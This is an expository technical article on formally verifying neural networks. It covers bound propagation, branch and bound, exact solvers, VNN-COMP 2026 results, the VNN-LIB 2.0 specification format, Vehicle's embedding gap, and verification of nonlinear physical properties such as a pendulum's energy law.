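# Verifying neural networks against symmetries, physical laws and other properties beyond adversarial robustness

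## What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers usually judge a trained network by running it on new examples and counting the errors. This checks only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs the network accepts, and researchers have repeatedly found networks with good test scores whose output changes when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. In neural network verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a stated property of the trained network holds for every input in a given set.

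The property has to be weaker than "the network gives the right answer". Albarghouthi notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks to do it. Bollig makes the same point about dogs in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). People can write down partial requirements, such as that a slightly altered picture should keep its label, a robot should stay under a speed limit, or a network that assigns credit should ignore certain facts about the applicant. Albarghouthi also lists consistency with the physical world. For example, a network that describes a scene should not place A on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A.

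### Specifications, counterexamples and local robustness

Write *f* for the network, *x* for an input (a list of numbers) and *f(x)* for the output. A specification consists of an input set *X* and a condition *P*, and it requires that

for every *x* in *X*, *P(x, f(x))* holds.

A counterexample is an input in *X* for which the condition fails. Some verifier terms come from logic solvers, which look for counterexamples. "SAT" means one exists, so the property is false, and "UNSAT" means none exists, so the property is true.

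The specification that has received most of the attention is local robustness. Take an image *x₀* that a classifier puts in class *t*. The classifier computes a score *yᵢ* for each class and picks the highest. The input set contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of *x₀* by at most some small number ε, which makes it a box: each input ranges over its own interval, independently of the others. The condition is

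*y_t − yᵢ > 0* for every other class *i*.

Each of these inequalities is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of outputs with a constant. The property is local because it concerns only the neighbourhood of one image.

Falsification, the search for an input that violates a specification, takes little compute. A program starts at a point in *X*, computes the direction in which *y_t − yᵢ* falls fastest, takes a step that way, and moves back into *X* if it has left. It repeats this from many starting points. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems called SoundnessBench, whose makers planted counterexamples that gradient search has trouble finding.

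A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, so the difficulty is in staying sound while often giving a definite answer.

### One small network, three methods

Most verification methods were developed for networks built from ReLUs. The function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies this function. The unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. It is linear in either state, so the difficulty of verification comes entirely from not knowing which state each unit is in.

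A network with one input and two such units is enough to show the methods:

*f(x)* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), with input set [0, 2] and condition *f(x)* ≤ 1.

The graph rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards, so the property is true. The task is to prove this with a procedure that would also work on a network whose graph nobody can draw.

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. For *x* in [0, 2], the first unit outputs something in [0, 2]. The second unit receives *x* − 1, which lies in [−1, 1], and outputs something in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second unit's lower bound from the first unit's upper bound gives *f(x)* ≤ 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. The first unit outputs 2 only at *x* = 2, and the second outputs 0 only when *x* ≤ 1, but interval arithmetic doesn't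 account for both units receiving the same *x*.

Linear bound propagation keeps that record. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, a method that encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. It then substitutes these linear bounds backwards, layer by layer, until the bound on the output is a linear function of the input, whose maximum over a box has a simple formula. The region between the two lines is a relaxation, meaning it contains every input-output pair the unit can produce and some it cannot, so a proof over the region also covers the unit.

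In the example the first unit is never inactive, so it equals *x* exactly. The second unit, with *z* = *x* − 1 between −1 and 1, lies below the line (*z* + 1)/2 and above any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1. None of these lower lines is the best everywhere, and *Fastened CROWN* (2019) counts every one of them as a tightest lower bound. The network subtracts the second unit, so an upper bound on *f* needs a lower line:

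*f(x)* ≤ *x* − α(*x* − 1) = (1 − α)*x* + α,

which is largest at *x* = 2, where it equals 2 − α. The slope α = 0 gives 2, no better than intervals. A slope of ½ gives 1.5, and α = 1 gives 1, which proves the property. Current verifiers therefore treat the slopes as numbers to tune by gradient ascent. Tuning cannot make the verifier unsound, because every slope in the range gives a valid bound.

Choosing the slope well is not always enough. Consider *h(x)* = ReLU(*x* − 1) − ReLU(*x* − 1), two identical units that cancel, so *h* is 0 everywhere. The relaxation treats the units separately and bounds *h* above by *x*/2 − α(*x* − 1). This bound is α at *x* = 0 and 1 − α at *x* = 2, so no slope α brings its maximum below ½.

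Branch and bound gets past this by splitting the problem into cases. In the first example, we can split the input set at *x* = 1. On [0, 1] the second unit is inactive and *f(x)* = *x*, which is at most 1. On [1, 2] both units are active and *f(x)* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The property holds in both cases, so it holds on the whole input set. Plain intervals would still fail on [1, 2], where they again give 2 − 0, because the proof needs the two *x* terms to cancel. The same split reduces *h* to exactly 0 on both sides.

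On a real network, a verifier either splits the range of one input in two or picks an undecided ReLU and considers each of its two states separately. It computes new bounds for each case, drops the cases where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. Once every ReLU in a case has a known state, the network is linear and the verifier no longer needs to approximate it. Splitting on ReLUs therefore always ends in a proof or a counterexample, ignoring rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

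### Exact solvers and the worst case

General-purpose solvers can do the same job. In mixed-integer programming all constraints are linear, but some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the usual encoding of a ReLU. For the unit *y* = ReLU(*x* − 1) above, it uses an extra variable *s* and a switch *d* that is 0 or 1:

*x* − 1 = *y* − *s*, 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 1 − *d*, 0 ≤ *s* ≤ *d*.

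When *d* = 0, *s* must be 0 and the unit is active, so *y* = *x* − 1. When *d* = 1, *y* must be 0. The solver finds that the maximum of *x* − *y* for *x* in [0, 2] is 1. Setting the limits on *y* and *s* requires knowing in advance how large the unit's input can get, so even this exact method relies on bound propagation.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. Using one naively on a network with *n* ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex algorithm for linear constraints so that a ReLU's input and output can be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs these inconsistencies one by one and splits into cases only on the ReLUs that keep needing repair. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each remaining ReLU was active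 or inactive.

No refinement of this kind removes the worst-case difficulty. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear specification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Katz and colleagues stated the result, and Sälzer and Lange later found and closed gaps in both halves of the proof. The hard part is finding which ReLUs are active. Once those are known, only a linear program remains, which is easy to solve. The problem stays NP-complete even with one hidden layer and a single output, though capping the number of ReLUs makes it solvable in polynomial time. In practice, run times vary enormously between networks of the same size, and the worst case is a poor guide to the run time for any particular network.

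### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their solver on the ACAS Xu networks, which researchers still use. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation, both in discrete steps. Each network has six hidden layers,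 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

One of the flying specifications requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead, and Katz and colleagues proved it on all 42 networks they checked. Another limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved that one on 41 networks, in a total of nearly 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. For a third, the solver found counterexamples on 35 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the specification had not allowed for. A verifier determines whether a network meets the specification as written, but not whether the specification expresses what its author meant.

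In the same experiments, proof time grew quickly with the size of the input set. Proving local robustness around one test point took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

### The annual competition

Since 2020 the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run the leading tools on a common set of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark (a family of related problems) so that the best tool gets 100.

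The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, including 186 from ACAS Xu, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Thirteen tools entered. The table shows the top five and one lower-ranked entry.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
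| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on CROWN and combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many cases at once. Ladner and colleagues report that tools of this type again performed best. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that every team used ordinary processors in 2020, but by 2022 the top three all used GPUs and branch and bound.

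SuperSimple gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, entered it as a deliberately minimal baseline. It uses gradient search to look for counterexamples, then computes linear bounds with tuned slopes, without any splitting. It found most of the counterexamples that the winner found but only about a quarter as many proofs. Part of that gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and on fewer benchmarks.

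Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second in both tracks of the competition. It uses much the same techniques as the winner, including a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. The organisers listed one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck.

### Where richer properties leave the standard form

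Local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties both require that, for every input in a box, the outputs of a single run of the network satisfy linear inequalities. Symmetries and physical laws often differ from this form in one or more of four ways.

Some conditions are nonlinear. In one competition benchmark, networks predict how to operate a power grid, and the laws of alternating current contain squares, sines and cosines of the predicted quantities. The verifier must therefore bound the values of these functions as well as the network's outputs.

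Other properties compare several runs of a network. For example, the small network *f* never decreases if *f(x)* ≤ *f(x′)* whenever *x* ≤ *x′*. Only a pair of inputs can violate this, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together, with twice as many ReLUs. A relaxation that treats the copies separately loses the link between them, as it did with *h*. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a two-copy version of robustness over the whole input domain, but succeeded only on small networks.

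The input set may also have a shape other than a box. For example, the pairs with *x* ≤ *x′* fill a triangle. Rotating an image gradually through ten degrees traces a curve in the space of all images, and the smallest box around that curve consists almost entirely of images that no rotation produces. A verifier that works on the box may report one of these images as a counterexample, even though the property holds everywhere on the curve.

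Finally, a condition can involve derivatives. A network that approximates the solution of a differential equation must have the right slope as well as the right value. Bounds on *f* do not control its slope, because two functions can stay within a thousandth of each other while one is flat and the other zigzags steeply. The verifier therefore has to bound the derivative separately. In a ReLU network, the derivative jumps wherever a unit switches state. In the worked example, the derivative of *f* is 1 just below *x* = 1, 0 just above it, and undefined at *x* = 1.

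## Writing a property in a form a verifier accepts

Before a verifier can check a symmetry or a physical law, someone has to write the property in a file the verifier can read. The competition uses two files per problem. One holds the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a general format for moving trained models between software packages. The other holds the specification in VNN-LIB, a small language modelled on the input format of SMT solvers. The tools can't check a property that doesn't fit into these two files, even if it would be easy to prove.

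### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could express

The first worked example, *f(x)* ≤ 1 for every *x* in [0, 2], takes three lines:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 2.0))
(assert (> Y_0 1.0))
```

Each line is a constraint, with the operator in front of its two arguments. X_0 is the network's first input and Y_0 is its first output. The three lines together describe a counterexample, so an answer of "unsat" proves the property. This is why the third line negates the property, which whoever writes the specification has to do by hand.

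It is easy to specify the safe outputs when the competition's rules require the unsafe ones. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) does this for a cruise-control network whose acceleration must stay between −3 and 1. Under the competition's rules, a verifier would treat those constraints as describing a violation and report "sat" as soon as it found an acceleration in the safe range. The paper's text also gives the range as −1 to 3, which contradicts its formula.

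Version 1.0 assumes a single network with one input tensor and one output tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions). It therefore can't express monotonicity, which involves two runs, or any comparison between a network and its retrained successor. It also provides no way to refer to a value inside the network, use a sine, or specify whether the numbers are exact reals or the 32-bit approximations that computers work with. Even properties it can express may be long. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of local robustness for one small image, which takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in this format.

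The format also had no fixed meaning. Roy, Antony and colleagues report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that it had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. Specialists still disagree about what it could express. Roy and colleagues say it had the same arithmetic as its successor, while Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. ONNX has a similar weakness. Its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in image networks, in one sentence, stating that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

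### Moving the property into the network

Researchers avoided these limits by encoding part of the property as extra layers of the network. The VNN-LIB specification then needs only simple bounds on the new outputs.

The LinearizeNN benchmark does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its makers had approximated the controller by a set of linear formulas, each valid in one region, and wanted to prove that the approximation error stays within known limits:

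*Ax* + *b* + *l* ≤ *f(x)* ≤ *Ax* + *b* + *u*.

The condition on the output includes the input *x*, which the old format could not handle. The solution was to add a skip connection, which carries the input unchanged past the other layers so that *x* appears next to *f(x)* in the output. A further linear layer combines the two, and the condition becomes a set of limits on the result. Nine tools solved all 60 of these problems in 2026.

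The network in the power-grid benchmark has two parts. The first makes the prediction, using only weighted sums and ReLUs, and the second computes how far the prediction violates each constraint. This puts all the trigonometry in the ONNX file, so the VNN-LIB file only has to limit the size of each violation. For properties that compare two runs, a single file combines two copies of the network. It takes *x* and *x′* as one long input and returns *f(x)* and *f(x′)* as one long output.

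The verified file, however, is no longer the deployed file, and the proof now depends on the script that built the extended network. If the script gets a sign wrong in a violation formula, the verifier may prove a true statement about the wrong function. Merging also slows verification, because the verifier no longer has the information that the two halves are the same network and so cannot reuse bounds from one for the other.

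Sometimes the substitution extends to the whole model. A learned database index can consist of many small networks arranged in a tree, where the first one decides which of the others to run. The NN4Sys benchmark replaces the tree with one larger network, trained for the purpose, because this switch was inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle. A proof about the replacement doesn't apply to the original index.

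Even without extra layers, the ONNX file is usually a translation of a network trained in another framework. Cordeiro and colleagues note that most verification papers assume the guarantee also holds for the original network.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 2.0 appeared in December 2025, along with ready-made parsers, as Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025). A query in the new format first declares its networks and then constrains them. After an opening line with the version number, this is a complete query for whether the small network *f* ever decreases on [0, 2]:

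```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 2.0)))
(assert (and (>= X2[0] 0.0) (<= X2[0] 2.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] Y2[0]))
```

The first three lines introduce a network *f* with an input X and an output Y, each a tensor holding one real number (`real [1]`). The next four lines introduce a second run, *g*, with its own input and output, and `equal-to` specifies that both runs use the same ONNX file. The first two assertions keep both inputs in [0, 2], and the third puts them in order. The last describes the violation, in which the smaller input gives the larger output. Since *f* rises and then stays flat, the correct answer is "unsat". If the last line had `>=` instead of `>`, any two equal inputs would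 count as a counterexample, and the verifier would report a true property as false. If a network has several inputs and should be monotone in only one, the specification also needs equalities such as `(== X[1] X2[1])` to hold the others fixed.

The related declaration `isomorphic-to` is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both declarations let the verifier transfer bounds from one network to the other. `declare-hidden` lets an author name an intermediate value in the network and constrain it like an output.

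Every tensor has a number type, such as `float32` (32-bit floating point) or `int32` (whole numbers). The format never converts between types, so a user can declare both a network and its low-precision copy but cannot subtract their outputs if the types differ. The exception is `real`, which works for any network. It lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the result may then not hold for the program that runs. Most current verifiers work this way, and Roy and colleagues chose to label the assumption explicitly rather than exclude those verifiers.

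The new standard also has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. Given the network files, a query is satisfiable if some input tensors make all its assertions true at once. This definition depends on which function an ONNX file computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics of its own. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including its number types and the function each file stands for, and define VNN-LIB relative to that list. A query about an ONNX network will have an exact meaning once someone supplies these definitions for ONNX. A working group has been preparing definitions for part of ONNX since 2024, with no release date so far.

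They also wrote out the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant (a program that mechanically checks definitions and proofs that people write). Agda rejects a definition that doesn't fit with the others. The Agda version gives developers a precise statement to prove their verifiers correct against, but it doesn't by itself make any verifier correct.

The arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, joined by "and" and "or". Users can multiply two variables, so they can write quadratic conditions directly. There is no sine, exponential or division, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its extra layers. A list of equalities can express a quarter turn of an image, which only rearranges pixels, but a turn through any angle between 0 and 10 degrees needs sines and cosines. Users also cannot write quantifiers. Each query is a search for a single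 input that meets the conditions, so it cannot express the requirement that every state of a system has some safe action. Derivatives of the network are also unavailable, though developers have proposed adding them.

### Adoption in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues describe version 2.0 as widely adopted, but a tool could compete in the main track without reading it, because all 24 benchmarks there came in both versions. Four benchmarks in the smaller extended track, with 50 queries each, came only in version 2.0.

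| Benchmark | Tools that solved any | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | 5 | 34 | 16 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 4 | 46 | 4 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Smart-turn multimodal | 2 | 0 | 50 |

Only six of the thirteen tools solved any of these queries. Every query in the last two benchmarks has a counterexample, so these benchmarks show that tools can read the new constructs and search for violations, but not that they can prove a property holds. The isomorphic benchmark is better evidence of that, because it produced proofs for 46 pairs of networks.

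On the 50 cruise-control queries, the winner received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the organisers must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample on at least one query. Their rules permit this when the computed output meets the counterexample's constraints only to within 0.0001.

### The embedding gap

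A precise query can still be about the wrong quantities, because engineers state requirements in metres and seconds, while networks usually receive rescaled numbers without units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two. Their example is a car that must never leave a straight road 6 metres wide, despite a cross-wind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network reads the current sensor value *x* and the previous value *p*, both measured from the middle of the road, and returns a change in sideways velocity, *c(x, p)*.

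No verifier can prove this from the network alone, because the claim also involves the wind and the motion of the car. The first step is to find a condition on the network that is strong enough. In this model, each new position is the old position plus the velocity and the wind speed, and a little algebra gives

next position = [*c(x, p)* + 2*x* − *p*] + change in wind − 2 × (error in *x*) + error in *p*.

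If the bracket always stays below 1.25 in size, the next position is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 metres from the middle, so the car is still on the road. The readings themselves never exceed 3.25 while the car is on the road. The network therefore has to satisfy

|*c(x, p)* + 2*x* − *p*| < 1.25 whenever |*x*| ≤ 3.25 and |*p*| ≤ 3.25.

The network does not receive *x* and *p*, though. It receives *x₀* = (*x* + 4)/8 and *x₁* = (*p* + 4)/8, which rescale the range from −4 to 4 metres to the range from 0 to 1. In these terms, with *y₀* for the output, the condition becomes

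2.75 < *y₀* + 16*x₀* − 8*x₁* < 5.25 whenever *x₀* and *x₁* lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

A verifier can check this version, but a road engineer would struggle to recognise it as a statement about staying on the road. The argument about wind and position can be handled in a proof assistant, which can't handle a large network. Neither tool checks the translation between the two conditions. People write the specification separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and judge informally that the three versions agree.

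Vehicle is a language for writing the specification once, in metres, together with the rescaling. Its compiler eliminates the physical variables and produces queries for Marabou, an SMT-based verifier. The car's specification produces two queries, one for each side of the inequality. Vehicle converts any counterexample Marabou finds back into metres. It also generates a training objective from the same specification. Vehicle exports the verification result to the proof assistant Agda, where Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof about the car by induction over time steps. Agda accepts the result without checking it, but Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends the export to other proof assistants.

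The car is a toy example, as its makers acknowledge, and its controller has three layers. Vehicle also accepts only specifications that Marabou can handle. If a specification multiplies two variables or mixes "for every" with "there exists", the compiler stops and reports where the problem is.

Rescaling is easy because it loses nothing, but discrete inputs are harder. Suppose a network receives "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. To represent this input exactly, a verifier would have to treat the two values as separate cases, which takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs. The usual solution is therefore to allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. As with the box around a set of rotated images, the verifier may then return a meaningless counterexample, such as one at 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

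### Is verification a programming-language problem?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has put most of its effort into faster algorithms and too little into languages. They want five things from a verification tool: a specification language with an exact meaning, support for crossing the embedding gap, a link between the verified network and the code that runs, proofs that a separate program can check, and training from the same specification. No tool in their comparison had all five, and they credited α,β-CROWN, the best performer in the competition, with none. In the long term, they favour a single language for the network, its training and its required properties, or failing that, formally defined interfaces between existing languages.

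Several of them build the tools in the comparison, including Vehicle, and the criteria suit those tools. The examples still support their main complaint. A reversed output constraint, a wrong sign in an added layer or a mistake in rescaling can each lead to a valid proof of the wrong property, and better bound propagation would not catch the error. VNN-LIB 2.0 has since supplied much of the precise semantics they asked for. But a better specification language doesn't tighten loose bounds, and Vehicle can't prove anything about a network that Marabou couldn't prove from a correct handwritten query.

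## Properties that are nonlinear in inputs and outputs

A pendulum with friction loses energy as it swings, so a network trained to simulate it should never predict an increase in energy. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, this requirement contains squares of the network's inputs and outputs. A verifier designed for local robustness can't check it, because such a verifier only compares weighted sums with constants.

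Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to verify properties other than robustness. They tested their method on a learned model of a pendulum, an image classifier whose wrong labels should still be close in meaning to the right ones, and a system that adds handwritten digits.

### Replacing the weighted sum with a function

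Qin and colleagues write every specification as

*F(x, f(x))* ≤ 0 for every *x* in the input set,

where *F* can depend on both the input and the output. Local robustness fits this form with *F* = *yᵢ* − *y_t*, once for each wrong class *i*. For the pendulum, *F* is the energy after a time step minus the energy before it. Falsification hardly changes, because a program can follow the gradient of *F* as easily as the gradient of a difference between two scores. Proofs need something new.

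Verifiers could already handle some nonlinear functions inside a network, such as the sigmoid. Each sigmoid unit maps one number to another, so the verifier can bound each unit separately. A nonlinear specification may combine many outputs in one formula, so bounding them one at a time no longer works.

The solution is to relax the specification as well as the network. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Qin and colleagues call a specification convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can find a convex set that contains every triple (*x*, *y*, *z*) with *z* = *F(x, y)*, where *x* lies in a given box of possible inputs and *y* in a given box of possible outputs. Bound propagation supplies the output box. The verifier then looks for the largest *z* for which the triple lies in the convex set and the values in each layer satisfy that layer's relaxation.

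Every real run of the network satisfies all these constraints, so the true value of *F* cannot exceed this maximum. If the maximum is below zero, *F* is negative for every input and the property holds, so the method is sound. It is incomplete because a maximum above zero may come from a combination of values that the network never produces, which leaves the property undecided.

Convexity matters because any local maximum of a convex problem is also a global maximum, so a solver can stop once it can't improve further. On the original problem, the same solver might stop at a lower local maximum, and a negative value there would not prove that the global maximum is negative.

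### A spinning body slowed by friction

Suppose a network predicts the spin rate of a body one time step ahead, and that it has learned the rule *ω′* = 0.92*ω*. With a moment of inertia of 1, the kinetic energy is ½*ω*². The input set is 1 ≤ *ω* ≤ 1.2, and the condition is

½*ω′*² − ½*ω*² ≤ 0.

Interval bounds place *ω′* between 0.92 and 1.104. The largest energy change they allow is ½(1.104² − 1²), or about 0.109, so they can't rule out an increase in energy. This figure combines the fastest possible output with the slowest possible input, but the output is 1.104 only when the input is 1.2.

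Substituting *ω′* = 0.92*ω* restores the relationship between *ω′* and *ω*. The energy change is then ½(0.8464 − 1)*ω*² = −0.0768*ω*², so the energy falls by at least 0.0768.

A real network contains ReLUs, and nobody can make this substitution by hand. The convex relaxation reaches the same answer in a way that carries over to larger networks. Write *s* for *ω*² and *s′* for *ω′*². The graph of a square lies below its chord, the straight line joining the two ends of the range, so

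*s′* ≤ 2.024*ω′* − 1.0157, and *s* ≥ *ω*².

The network contributes the constraint *ω′* = 0.92*ω*. Together these give

½(*s′* − *s*) ≤ ½(1.8621*ω* − 1.0157 − *ω*²),

which decreases over the whole range and equals −0.0768 at *ω* = 1. Nothing is lost in this case, because the worst input lies at the end of the range, where the chord touches the curve.

### Relaxing products and probabilities

For a general quadratic condition, the verifier collects the number 1, the inputs and the outputs in one list *v*. Any quadratic function of inputs and outputs is then a sum of terms *Qᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ* with fixed coefficients *Qᵢⱼ*. The verifier replaces each product *vᵢvⱼ* with a new variable *Mᵢⱼ*. The condition is now linear in the new variables, and its nonlinearity is confined to the requirement that each *Mᵢⱼ* equals *vᵢvⱼ*, written *M* = *vv*ᵀ. The relaxation replaces this equation with weaker constraints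 that are easier to handle.

Some of them come from the known ranges. If *a* is at least *l* and *b* is at least *m*, then (*a* − *l*)(*b* − *m*) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

*ab* ≥ *ma* + *lb* − *lm*.

The right-hand side is linear. Other combinations of the lower and upper limits of *a* and *b* give another lower bound and two upper bounds, known as McCormick envelopes. For squares, the verifier uses the curve as a lower bound and the chord as an upper bound, as in the example.

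The last constraint requires *M* − *vv*ᵀ to be positive semidefinite. This means that for any weighted sum of the entries of *v*, the square computed from *M* must be at least the true square. For instance, *M*₁₁ − 2*M*₁₂ + *M*₂₂ must be at least (*v*₁ − *v*₂)². The range constraints treat each pair of variables separately, whereas this one links all the products. It turns the problem into a semidefinite program, which is still convex but slower to solve.

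The semidefinite constraint requires extra work but helped only a little on the pendulum. Adding it to the relaxation for one of their networks let Qin and colleagues prove the energy law for 0.9% more of the test points when the input boxes around them were small, and 4.8% more when the boxes were larger.

Probabilities need a different treatment. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, *pⱼ* = exp(*yⱼ*) / Σ exp(*yₖ*), so each probability depends on every score. Suppose the specification limits a weighted average of the probabilities, Σ *dⱼpⱼ* ≤ ε. The denominator is always positive, so multiplying by it gives an equivalent condition:

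Σ (*dⱼ* − ε) exp(*yⱼ*) ≤ 0.

Each exponential now depends on one score and can have its own bounds. The exponential curve lies below its chord and above its tangents. If the verifier uses the chord as the upper bound and a few tangents as lower bounds, every constraint is linear.

The narrower the score ranges found by bound propagation, the tighter these bounds are. For a score between 0 and 2, the chord at the midpoint is 4.19 and the exponential is 2.72. For a score between 0 and 1, the values are 1.86 and 1.65, so halving the range cuts the error at the midpoint by a factor of seven.

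### The pendulum experiment

Qin and colleagues tried to prove their specifications only within small boxes around examples from a test set, not over a whole input domain. They reported the share of examples for which they had a proof and the share for which gradient search with 20 random restarts found no counterexample. The share for which the specification holds lies between these two figures, so a small gap means that the relaxation is tight.

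For the pendulum, they used the physics simulator MuJoCo to generate 90,000 pairs of consecutive states, 0.1 seconds apart, and set aside 27,000 pairs for testing. The network has two layers and only 120 parameters. It receives the pendulum's horizontal position, vertical position and rescaled angular velocity, and predicts the same three quantities for the next step.

The inputs were few enough that the researchers could also check the energy law by brute force on a fine grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02 (about a centimetre in position and 0.2 radians per second in angular velocity), the grid check found no violation for 73.98% of the test points. The relaxation proved the law for 70.00% of them and ran about ten times faster. At a radius of 0.06, the gap between the two methods grew to 22.05 percentage points.

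Every violation found on the grid is real, so the law fails somewhere near roughly a quarter of the test points, and no verifier could have proved it for all inputs. The grid can miss violations between its points, so finding none does not prove that the law holds. Some of the violations it does find may be harmless, because a box lets the horizontal and vertical positions vary independently and so contains states in which the rod has changed length. Excluding those states would require a curved input set.

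The researchers also tested whether a network that satisfies a specification more often is a better network. They trained a second pendulum model for comparison. Model A had been penalised during training for getting the energy wrong and for letting it increase, while model B had only learned to predict the next state. For model A, the verifier proved that the energy law held within a radius of 0.06 of the test point in 64.16% of cases, compared with 34.53% for model B. The researchers then ran each model for 200 steps, feeding every prediction back in as the next input. Model A followed the simulator closely and came to rest hanging straight down, while model B kept swinging.

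A test of average error on single predictions would have favoured model B (0.054 against 0.072). This is the paper's best argument for checking physical laws as well as accuracy. However, the comparison covers only two networks, and the researchers had trained one of them to respect energy. That extra training could have improved both the long simulation and the share of proofs, so one may not predict the other in general.

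The figures for model A are also inconsistent. Enlarging a box cannot remove a violation, so the grid result at radius 0.06 can be no higher than the 73.98% at radius 0.02. Subtracting the gap of 22.05 points leaves at most 51.93% proved, but the comparison with model B gives 64.16% for model A at radius 0.06.

### Absurd mistakes and sums of digits

The image experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Mistaking a dog for a cat is often less serious than mistaking a tree for a car, but a robustness specification treats the two errors alike. Qin and colleagues therefore used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to assign a distance to each pair of classes. The distances range from 0 for car and truck to 0.28 for pairs such as cat and airplane. They do not always match intuition, since bird and frog are closer (0.08) than cat and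 dog (0.13).

The specification limits the expected distance between the true and predicted classes to 0.23 when the image changes slightly. The expectation uses the classifier's own probabilities, so it measures how the classifier spreads its confidence rather than how often it is wrong.

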